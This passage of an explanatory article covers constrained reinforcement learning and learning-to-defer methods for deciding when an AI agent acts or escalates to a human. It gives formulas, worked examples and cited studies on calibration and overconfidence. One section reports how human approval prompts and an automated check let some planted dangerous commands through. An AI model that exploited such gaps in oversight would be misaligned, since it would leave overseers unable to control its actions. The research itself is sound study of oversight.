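# Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Deciding When an AI Agent Should Escalate to a Human

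## What it means for an agent to learn when to escalate

An AI agent takes actions, such as issuing a refund or editing a file, as well as producing text. It escalates when it hands a decision to a human instead of acting. Constrained reinforcement learning is one way to train an agent to choose between acting and escalating. The agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measured quantity, such as the damage from its mistakes or the staff time it uses, under a stated limit.

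Suppose an agent handles 100 customer requests a day for an online shop, such as requests for refunds, changes of address or explanations of charges. It can deal with each request itself or escalate it to a member of staff, who takes about five minutes and, for simplicity, always gets it right. On its own, the agent would handle 90 requests correctly and 10 wrongly, with no certain way of telling which are which. If it never escalates, staff spend no time on requests, but 10 customers get a wrong decision. Escalating everything prevents those errors but takes about 500 minutes of staff time, the same as having no agent.

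A more useful agent might escalate 20 requests, including 8 of the 10 it would have got wrong. Staff time falls to 100 minutes. The agent acted in 2 cases when it should have asked, and asked in 12 when it could have acted. The shop can reduce either error by making the agent more or less cautious, but to reduce both it needs an agent that is better at telling the 10 requests it would get wrong from the 90 it would get right. Both errors are hard to count, because a wrong refund may be discovered weeks later or never, and an unnecessary escalation looks the same as a necessary one when nobody sees what the agent would have done.

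*Learning When to Automate* (2026), a study of queues shared by chatbots and staff, uses customer support as its standard example of this arrangement. It also mentions fraud detection, where software clears routine transactions and analysts review the uncertain ones. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working support agent at the company T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme. At each turn the agent can answer, ask the customer to clarify, hand the conversation to a human operator, or return an outcome labelled "exit intent". In an eight-day randomised test, 80.8% of conversations closed without an operator, against 63.3% for the older scripted bot. A closed conversation is not always a solved problem, so the company also tracked the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to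 28.9%.

T-Tech wanted as much automation as possible with critical errors in fewer than 5% of the conversation segments that experts reviewed. The experts found them in 0.7%. The goal has the form of a constrained problem, but the company checked the 5% limit on live traffic and did not build it into training. The agent can look up information but cannot change anything in a customer's account, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

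### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning models an agent's work as a series of steps. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the information available to it. For the shop's agent, the state is the text of the request, the customer's order history and the number of escalations so far that day. The agent then takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The reward might be 1 for every correctly resolved request and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy*, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each available action in each state. This model is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

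The agent's aim is a high total of rewards over time. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define the expected total for a policy $\pi$, which written out term by term is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^{2}R_2+\cdots\right]$$

where $R_0$ is the reward at the first step, $R_1$ the reward at the second and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a point from the hundredth request of the day is worth 0.37 of a point from the first. With $\gamma=1$ all steps count equally, which suits a plain count such as the number of escalations in a day.

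Most training methods use two more quantities. The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average total reward the policy earns from state $s$ onwards. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much more reward the agent earns on average by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from state $s$ onwards. If the shop's agent earns an average of 40 points from some moment in the day onwards by following its policy, and 40.2 by escalating the current request and then following its policy, escalating has an advantage of 0.2.

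Training runs the policy many times, estimates which actions had a positive advantage, and makes those actions more probable. Because the agent has to try actions, including bad ones, to find out what they lead to, developers often keep early training away from real people. Stoianov and colleagues trained their agent on 4,270 past conversations, with saved copies of the customer data. In medicine, where experiments on patients can be unacceptable, *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a method that learns when to escalate entirely from records of what clinicians did.

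### Escalation as one more action

Joshi and colleagues add one action, written $\bot$, to the ordinary set $\mathcal{A}$, so the agent chooses from $\mathcal{A}\cup\{\bot\}$. When it picks $\bot$, the clinician decides at that step, and the agent chooses again at the next. T-Tech's agent similarly chooses between handing off and other outcomes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses only two actions, "AI" and "Human". A separate classifier supplies the machine's answer, and the policy learns only whose answer to use.

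Once the agent can escalate, how often it should do so depends on what is rewarded. If every resolved request earns a point, whoever resolves it, the shop's agent does best by escalating all 100 requests, since staff are never wrong. If only the agent's own successes earn points and its mistakes lose none, it does best by never escalating. The designer has to account for what these rewards leave out. One option is a fixed penalty for each escalation, which determines how doubtful a case must be before escalating is worthwhile. The constrained approach instead tracks escalations separately from the reward and limits them.

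That idea comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, which Kushwaha and colleagues credit to Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman studied a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, low losses and high throughput. The controller optimises one objective while keeping the others within set bounds, rather than blending them all into one score. The theory is general and does not require any of the actions to be a call to a human. For the shop, the bounded quantity could be the harm from the agent's own decisions or the minutes of staff time it uses.

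### Learning to defer

The other source of the subject is classification, the task of assigning a label to a case. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) traces this line to Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer, for a smaller penalty than they would receive for a mistake. In Chow's setting every refusal carries the same penalty, so the choice to refuse does not depend on how good whoever takes over is.

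Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the name "learning to defer" for a version that takes the human's accuracy into account. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and does badly on a rare form without pigment. Even when its confidence is low, the model should answer such cases itself if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form. The paper also proves that the older approach is a special case of learning to defer. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the two objectives coincide with a suitable penalty for passing.

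The version that most later work builds on is from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A classifier $h$ predicts a label from the input $x$. A second function, the rejector $r$, outputs 0 to keep the case and 1 to pass it on. The true label is $y$ and the expert's answer is $m$. The system's loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\mathbb{1}\{m\neq y\}\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x)=1\}\right]$$

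where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. The total is the error rate of the two together. A designer can add a charge for the expert's time to the second term.

The best possible rule is therefore to pass the case on when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess. Suppose the shop's agent is 70% sure that a customer is owed a refund. It should escalate if staff get 90% of such cases right, but decide for itself if they get only 60% right.

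The loss jumps between whole errors, so gradient-based training, which needs a smooth slope to follow, cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as an extra label. The network gives a probability $p_k(x)$ to each ordinary label $k$ and a probability $p_\bot(x)$ to deferring, and training minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_\bot(x).$$

The first part rewards the network for finding the true label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on examples where the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this substitute loss is *consistent*, meaning that any model that minimises it also follows the best rule for the original loss. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function, so the guarantee does not cover restricted models. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* cites an example in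 which linear classifiers trained on a consistent loss keep making errors that an inconsistent loss would remove.

Limited models are also the reason to train $h$ and $r$ together. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case with two groups of examples and an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and fails on both. If it is trained jointly with the rejector, the rejector can send the larger group to the expert, so the classifier only has to fit the smaller one. The shop's agent could specialise in the same way, by getting good at refunds and escalating the disputes that staff handle well.

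This framework leaves out much of what an agent faces. It treats cases as independent draws from one distribution, so a decision on one request has no effect on the next. It also assumes the human stays the same. Madras and colleagues call the human decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Zhang and colleagues object that people tire as cases pile up. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) starts from Mozannar and Sontag's loss but deals with experts who change over time.

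The loss also leaves out lasting consequences. It counts a classifier's error once, whereas a wrong treatment changes the patient's condition for whoever treats them next. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues call it myopic to treat deferral as a one-off decision. Deferring too late can cause irreversible harm, but the expert is burdened if the agent defers too early. Their method compares deferring now with waiting one more step, and accounts for likely later deferrals in both estimates.

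A field experiment at the online marketplace Taobao suggests how much the timing of a hand-over can matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11,069 support chats from August 2024, which an AI agent handled under human supervision, with similar chats that a person handled from start to finish. When a monitoring algorithm handed a chat to a person because the problem was beyond the agent, the chat took 19.1% longer than its match, but customers were about as satisfied. When the trigger was the customer's frustration, which tended to show late in the conversation, ratings were 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale and 6 percentage points more customers had to make contact again. The staff who took over these chats also wrote less and offered fewer solutions. Timing may not explain the whole difference, since some angry customers would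 have been hard to satisfy whoever answered. Still, a loss function that scores each hand-over on its own cannot represent the harm done by waiting.

### Asking, interrupting and requiring approval

A person can become involved in an agent's work in three ways: the agent can escalate by asking for help, a human can interrupt without being asked, or a fixed rule can require approval before every action of a certain type. The agent's policy makes the choice only when the agent asks, so asking is the only one of the three that training can improve directly. In the Taobao chats, the agent did not choose when to hand over. The monitoring algorithm triggered a hand-over in 52.7% of all chats, supervisors stepped in on their own judgement in 12.3%, and the remaining 35.0% stayed with the AI throughout.

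All three occur in Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. That fits an agent that can tell when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Some stops are also not escalations. The agent handed over a decision in the 35% of stops where it offered the user a choice between approaches, but not in the 12% where it needed a password or other access.

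An agent that relies on its user to interrupt it needs that user to be watching and to notice mistakes in time. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users also let it run with full automatic approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

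A fixed approval rule does not depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it requires approval for harmless and dangerous actions alike. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Users do look harder at some requests than at others, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of permission prompts.

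On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the approval prompts for most individual and team subscribers with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

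## The rule for a single decision

Suppose the shop's agent has decided how to handle a refund request and can either act on its decision or escalate. Escalating takes five minutes of staff time. A wrong decision is as bad for the shop as losing 50 minutes of staff time, counting the money lost and the work of fixing the mistake. If the agent is 80% likely to be right, the expected loss from acting is 0.20 × 50 = 10 minutes, so it should escalate. If it is 95% likely to be right, the expected loss is 2.5 minutes, so it should act.

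DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the general rule. Let $c_l$ be the human cost of an escalation, $c_w$ the harm cost of a wrong action, and $p$ the probability that the agent is right. If the human never makes mistakes, escalating costs $c_l$ and acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. Escalating is cheaper when

$$c_l<(1-p)\,c_w,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p<\tau^{*}=1-\frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

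The best threshold is $\tau^{*}$ because the two choices cost the same at $p=\tau^{*}$. A higher threshold would send staff some requests that the agent could handle more cheaply, and a lower one would let the agent act on some requests that staff could handle more cheaply. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs. The shop's ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 0.90, a ratio of 2 would give 0.50, and a ratio of 100 would give 0.99.

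Chow's rule for declining to answer has the same form. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability, only knowing whether the probability is above the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the agent should act whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

### A human who can be wrong

If the human is right only with probability $h$, an escalation costs $c_l+(1-h)c_w$ on average. Setting this against $(1-p)c_w$ gives a new condition for escalating:

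$$p<h-\frac{c_l}{c_w}.$$

With staff who are right 95% of the time, the shop's threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. If the agent is 87% likely to be right about a request, acting loses 6.5 minutes on average. Escalating loses an average of 7.5 minutes, five for the work and 2.5 for the chance of a staff error.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule for a classifier that can pass cases to a second one that uses more compute. Mozannar and Sontag's rule is the special case with no penalty for calling the expert. A fixed threshold on the first classifier's confidence is optimal if the second is equally reliable on every case, but it can fail if the second is a specialist. Suppose the shop's staff are right on only 60% of disputed deliveries and the agent on 70%. With a threshold of 0.85, based on the staff's average accuracy,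 the agent would escalate these disputes and lose an average of 25 minutes on each, compared with 15 if it acted. If staff tire, $h$ also changes over time, as in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*.

A shop may find it easier to set a limit, such as 20 escalations in every 100 requests, than to put a price on each one. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any limit on the share of cases handed over leads to the same rule as some fixed price per case. Under a limit of 20, staff should get the 20 requests on which their help most improves the chance of a right answer, and the smallest of these 20 improvements is the implied price. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), which studies chains of language models, treats this price as a *shadow price*, the benefit of loosening the limit slightly. That interpretation holds for every budget if lower confidence always goes with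 a larger expected benefit per unit of cost. In constrained training, the Lagrange multiplier serves as this price.

### Calibration

The rule uses the true probability $p$, but the agent has only an estimate of it. An agent is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the decisions where its estimate is 80%. An error in the estimate adds no loss unless it puts a request on the wrong side of the threshold. In that case, if the human is always right, the avoidable loss is $c_w\,|p-\tau^{*}|$.

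With the earlier threshold of 0.90, an agent that overestimates its chance of success by 10 points will act on a request where its true chance is 82%. Acting loses 9 minutes on average, while escalating would have taken 5. An agent that underestimates its chance by 10 points will escalate a request where its true chance is 98%, which takes 5 minutes when acting would have lost an average of 1. Both errors waste four minutes on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction, because a bias of $\mu$ has the same effect as moving the threshold by $-\mu$.

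A constant bias is easy to repair, since the shop can subtract it. It is harder to repair estimates that do not separate good decisions from bad ones. If the shop's agent, which is right on 90% of requests, gives every one of them a 90% chance, it is perfectly calibrated and still cannot pick out its mistakes. Researchers therefore use several measures:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups decisions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual success.
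- *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.
- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It penalises both poor calibration and poor separation, and lower is better.

An agent's confidence estimates can be poorly calibrated but still rank problems reasonably well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that were well posed and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Its estimates ranked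 the problems reasonably well, however, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correcting before anyone reads it as a probability.

Correcting a model's confidence estimates helps only as far as the estimates rank working solutions above failed ones. In Kaddour, Patel and colleagues' *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), language models reviewed finished solutions to 100 programming tasks, each written by another copy of the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but 35% of the solutions worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77%, and 22% worked. A standard correction that fits past estimates to past results cut GPT-5.2-Codex's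 calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But this correction doesn't change the order of the estimates, and their AUROC was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the corrected estimates must therefore be fairly close to 35%, so a threshold of 0.90 would send nearly every solution to a human.

Overconfidence matters because it affects the decisions models make. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying one dollar for success and costing one dollar for failure. They chose contracts so that each model could complete half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit.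 Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and earned more, although it became no better at telling which contracts it could complete.

### Where language models put the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how cautious language models are when they are not told the costs. They used eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. The questions came from records of human decisions: whether a hotel guest kept a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The study treats the recorded decision as the right answer, so the human is correct by definition and the simpler threshold applies.

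Each test has two turns. In the first, the model reads the case and a hint about how accurate a simple rule is, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then makes a prediction and gives a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, it sees its prediction and chooses to implement it or escalate. Because the hint supplies an accuracy, differences between models should reflect how accurate a prediction must be before each one acts on it.

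All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as its *implicit threshold*. Neither model size nor family predicted this threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, while it was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, so by the fitted line they would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were always right.

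None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt gave no costs. By the formula above, a threshold of 53% is right when an error costs about twice as much as an escalation, and 91% is right when it costs about eleven times as much. The shop, whose ratio is 10, would get far too few escalations from GPT-5-mini and about the right number from GPT-5-nano. A company that replaces one model with another may change how cautious its agent is without noticing.

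To measure confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97% per model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. Confidence also did not predict how often a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but still escalated most of the time.

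This measure infers confidence from behaviour, so it also reflects any other effect of removing the hint. For at least one of the models, asking for its confidence directly gives a similar result. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-9B was asked for its chance of success before starting command-line tasks, its estimates were 38 points too high on one benchmark and 41 points too high on a harder one. In *Act or Escalate?*, the same model's inferred confidence was up to 41 points too high.

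DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fixed the cost ratio at 4, which makes 75% the right threshold, and counted how often two of the models made the lower-cost choice. All four conditions included the hint.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

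With reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B made more accurate predictions but escalated less, so its decisions were no better. Telling it the costs had little effect unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still includes some reasoning. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250, so small differences in the table may be noise.

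### Fine-tuning and self-knowledge

Further training had a larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the product with the cost of escalating. The training covered three of the four subjects and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then chose the option with the lower expected cost in every test for eleven of the twelve combinations of subject and wording, and in 98.3% of tests for the other. It also did so in every test on film ratings, the subject left out of training.

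When the prompt left out the hint, the score fell to about 84%. The fine-tuned model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well it could estimate its own accuracy, because a fixed guess gives the right choice in most of the test. The six cost ratios have thresholds of 0.50, 0.75, 0.875, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. A model that always guesses 80% will act at the lowest ratio and escalate at the four highest, and those choices are usually right. The guess matters most at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 0.75, and there the fine-tuned model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

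A model may not be able to find its own probability of being correct by introspection. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict which exam questions a given model would answer correctly. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's results at least as well as Llama3-70B did. Records of past results did improve the predictions, and a small model trained on the records of eight models gave better estimates than one trained only on the record of the model being predicted.

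Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, find a modest exception. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity and compared them on questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a classifier trained on the model's own activity predicted its correctness about 5% better than one trained on another model's, but it had no advantage in mathematics. For the shop, this suggests estimating $p$ from a log of how often the agent was right on similar requests, which is also the kind of information the hint supplied.

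### Deciding while the work is under way

So far the agent has estimated its chances once. On a longer task it sees new evidence at every step and can escalate partway through. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses this case for a small language model, the junior, which can hand a task to a larger one, the senior. The junior keeps a running belief $B_t$, the probability at step $t$ that its finished answer will be correct. At each step it produces a signal $e_t$, such as how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next words. The belief changes by Bayes' rule:

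$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\lambda(e_1)+\cdots+\lambda(e_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the junior's usual success rate and $\lambda(e)$ is the logarithm of how much more common the signal is in attempts that succeed than in attempts that fail. Suppose the junior usually succeeds 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in failures halves the odds and lowers the belief to 43%. A second such signal lowers it to 27%. The values of $\lambda$ come from past attempts with known results, because raw uncertainty is a poor guide by itself: a model can be confident and wrong.

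The simplest rule compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. Let $T$ be the number of steps and $\kappa$ the computing cost of each one, and let $h$, $c_l$ and $c_w$ now describe the senior. The junior should escalate if

$$B_t<h-\frac{c_l}{c_w}+\frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{c_w}.$$

At the last step, this is the threshold for a single decision. The threshold is higher at earlier steps, because escalating saves the cost of the remaining steps. Shaikh calls the rule *myopic* because it ignores the third option of working for one more step and then deciding. An agent with a belief of 60% might be at 90% or 30% after another step. The average is still 60%, but either result would make the choice clearer.

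The theory of *optimal stopping* puts a value on that option. Let $V_t(b)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the belief is $b$. Before the last step,

$$V_t(b)=\min\left\{c_l+(1-h)c_w,\;\;\kappa+\mathbb{E}\left[V_{t+1}(B_{t+1})\mid B_t=b\right]\right\}.$$

The first term is the cost of escalating now, and the second is the cost of taking one more step and then following the best policy. A computer solves the equation backwards from the last step, where the alternative to escalating is to answer at an expected cost of $(1-b)c_w$. Shaikh proves that the best policy is again a threshold on the belief at each step if the signals are independent given the outcome. Signals from real models are correlated, so the threshold policy is an approximation in practice. The thresholds can rise or fall over time, depending on whether further steps cost more than their information is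 worth.

A simulation of 40,000 queries, each up to 40 steps long, shows how much the myopic and optimal rules can differ. The junior succeeded 60% of the time and the senior 90%. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step. The myopic threshold starts at 0.828, well above the junior's 60%, so the junior escalated 62% of queries at the first step. The myopic rule reached 93.4% accuracy, with escalation and step penalties averaging 0.129 per query. The optimal thresholds stay between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where they jump to 0.75. They gave 96.0% accuracy with an average penalty of 0.111, and 40% of queries were escalated. A single constant threshold, tuned by trial, did almost as well, with 95.8% accuracy and the same average penalty. Both accuracies exceed the senior's 90% only because the simulated senior is as reliable on hard queries as on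 easy ones.

Calibration made more difference than the choice between those two policies. Shaikh proves that at the myopic threshold, using an estimate $\hat{B}_t$ in place of the true belief adds a cost of at most $c_w\,\mathbb{E}|B_t-\hat{B}_t|$, the cost of a mistake times the average error in the estimate. In a further simulation, when 30% of the queries that the junior would get wrong produced the signals of success, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, yet the escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%.

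Shaikh also tried the method on 257 programming tasks, using a junior version of Qwen2.5-Coder that solved 62.3% of them and a larger senior version that solved 80.9%. The belief's AUROC was close to chance at the start of an attempt, at 0.51, and rose to 0.76 by the end. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the junior escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone. Deciding only after each answer was complete gave the pair about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the junior alone. These counts weight the senior's and junior's tokens equally, although a larger model costs more to run. The test covered one pair of models and did not try the optimal-stopping thresholds.

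Asking a model partway through a task how likely it is to succeed works less well. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was nearly the same in successful and failed attempts. With a fixed threshold, such an agent would escalate late in most tasks whether or not anything was wrong. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked.

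Reinforcement learning can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state a confidence $c$ at every step of simulated household tasks. The agent's reward was $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if not. On average this reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of success. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, since only about 20% of its attempts succeeded. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent became better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. There were early signs of that second skill in another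 environment. This kind of training therefore helps more with deciding whether to start a task than with noticing that an attempt has gone wrong.

Shaikh's formulas describe the senior only by its accuracy and cost, so they also apply when the senior is a person. Five minutes of staff time costs far more than a few seconds of computing, so the term for the remaining steps almost vanishes and the myopic threshold stays close to $h-c_l/c_w$ throughout. Cheap steps also favour waiting, as in the simulation, where the optimal policy escalated before the last step only if the belief dropped below about 8%. Waiting is safe there because the junior's work has no effect until it submits its answer. An agent that issues refunds or deletes files as it goes can do damage before the last step, so it needs to apply the single-decision rule to each such action.

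The helper's accuracy $h$ also depends on which requests are escalated. The senior failed 19% of all the programming tasks, but 44% of those the junior had failed (43 of 97). A person may not share a language model's weaknesses to the same extent, but the requests an agent escalates are still likely to be harder than average. The shop would need to measure how often its staff are right on those requests.

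## Stating the problem as a reward, a cost and a limit

The rule for a single decision requires a weight for each mistake, which the shop set at 50 minutes of staff time. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) starts instead from a limit, such as a number of mistakes a day or an amount of staff time, and the weight follows from that limit.

### The formal problem

A CMDP is a Markov decision process with one or more costs added. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give each cost a function $C_i$, which assigns a number to every step just as the reward does, and a limit $d_i$. The expected total of a cost under policy $\pi$, written $J_{C_i}(\pi)$, has the same form as the expected total reward $J(\pi)$, with costs in place of rewards. The problem is

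$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i\;\text{ for every } i.$$

A policy that stays within every limit is *feasible*, and the agent should find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. It gains nothing by staying further inside a limit than it has to, and no amount of reward makes up for exceeding a limit. Under mild conditions, some best policy is *stationary*, meaning that it chooses actions based only on the current state. Anything that should affect the choice, such as the number of escalations so far that day, must therefore be part of the state.

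An agent that can escalate has two costs to control. The harm cost can be 1 for each wrong decision the agent makes, and the human cost 1 for each escalation. With $\gamma=1$, their expected totals are the average numbers of errors and escalations in a day. The shop can limit the harm and minimise the escalations,

$$\min_{\pi}\;J_{\text{human}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{harm}}(\pi)\le d,$$

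or limit the escalations and minimise the harm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;J_{\text{harm}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{human}}(\pi)\le b.$$

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising a reward of $-1$ per unit of it, so both problems are CMDPs.

A limit on harm suits an organisation that must keep errors below a set level and can add staff if needed. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) gives a bank's risk appetite and an online platform's safety guidelines as examples. In its model, such a limit also sets a minimum workload for staff, equal to the task arrival rate times the share of tasks too risky to automate. A limit on escalations suits an organisation whose staff numbers are fixed in the short run. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, call this an expert intervention budget, under which the classifier may pass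 at most a given share of cases to the expert.

### One hundred requests

In this example, an improved version of the shop's agent would make 6.7 errors a day if it never escalated. The shop can sort its requests into three types, and its staff make no errors.

| Type | Requests | Chance of error if the agent acts | Expected errors | Escalations per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70 | 1% | 0.7 | 100 |
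| Unusual | 20 | 10% | 2.0 | 10 |
| Risky | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The shop sets a limit of 2 errors a day on average. Escalating a risky request prevents more errors than escalating any other kind, so the agent should escalate all 10, which leaves 2.7 expected errors. To prevent the remaining 0.7, it should also escalate 7 of the 20 unusual requests, for a total of 17 escalations.

This is a small *linear programme*, a problem in which the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknowns multiplied by constants. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the average numbers of routine, unusual and risky requests that the agent escalates, the shop wants to minimise $x_1+x_2+x_3$ subject to

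$$0.01(70-x_1)+0.1(20-x_2)+0.4(10-x_3)\le 2,$$

with each $x$ between 0 and the number of requests of that type. The solution is $x_1=0$, $x_2=7$ and $x_3=10$.

The same method works when decisions affect later states. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the standard approach, which replaces the policy with a table of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected reward is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, and each expected cost is a similar sum, so all of them are linear in $x$. The frequencies must also be possible ones. For every state $s$,

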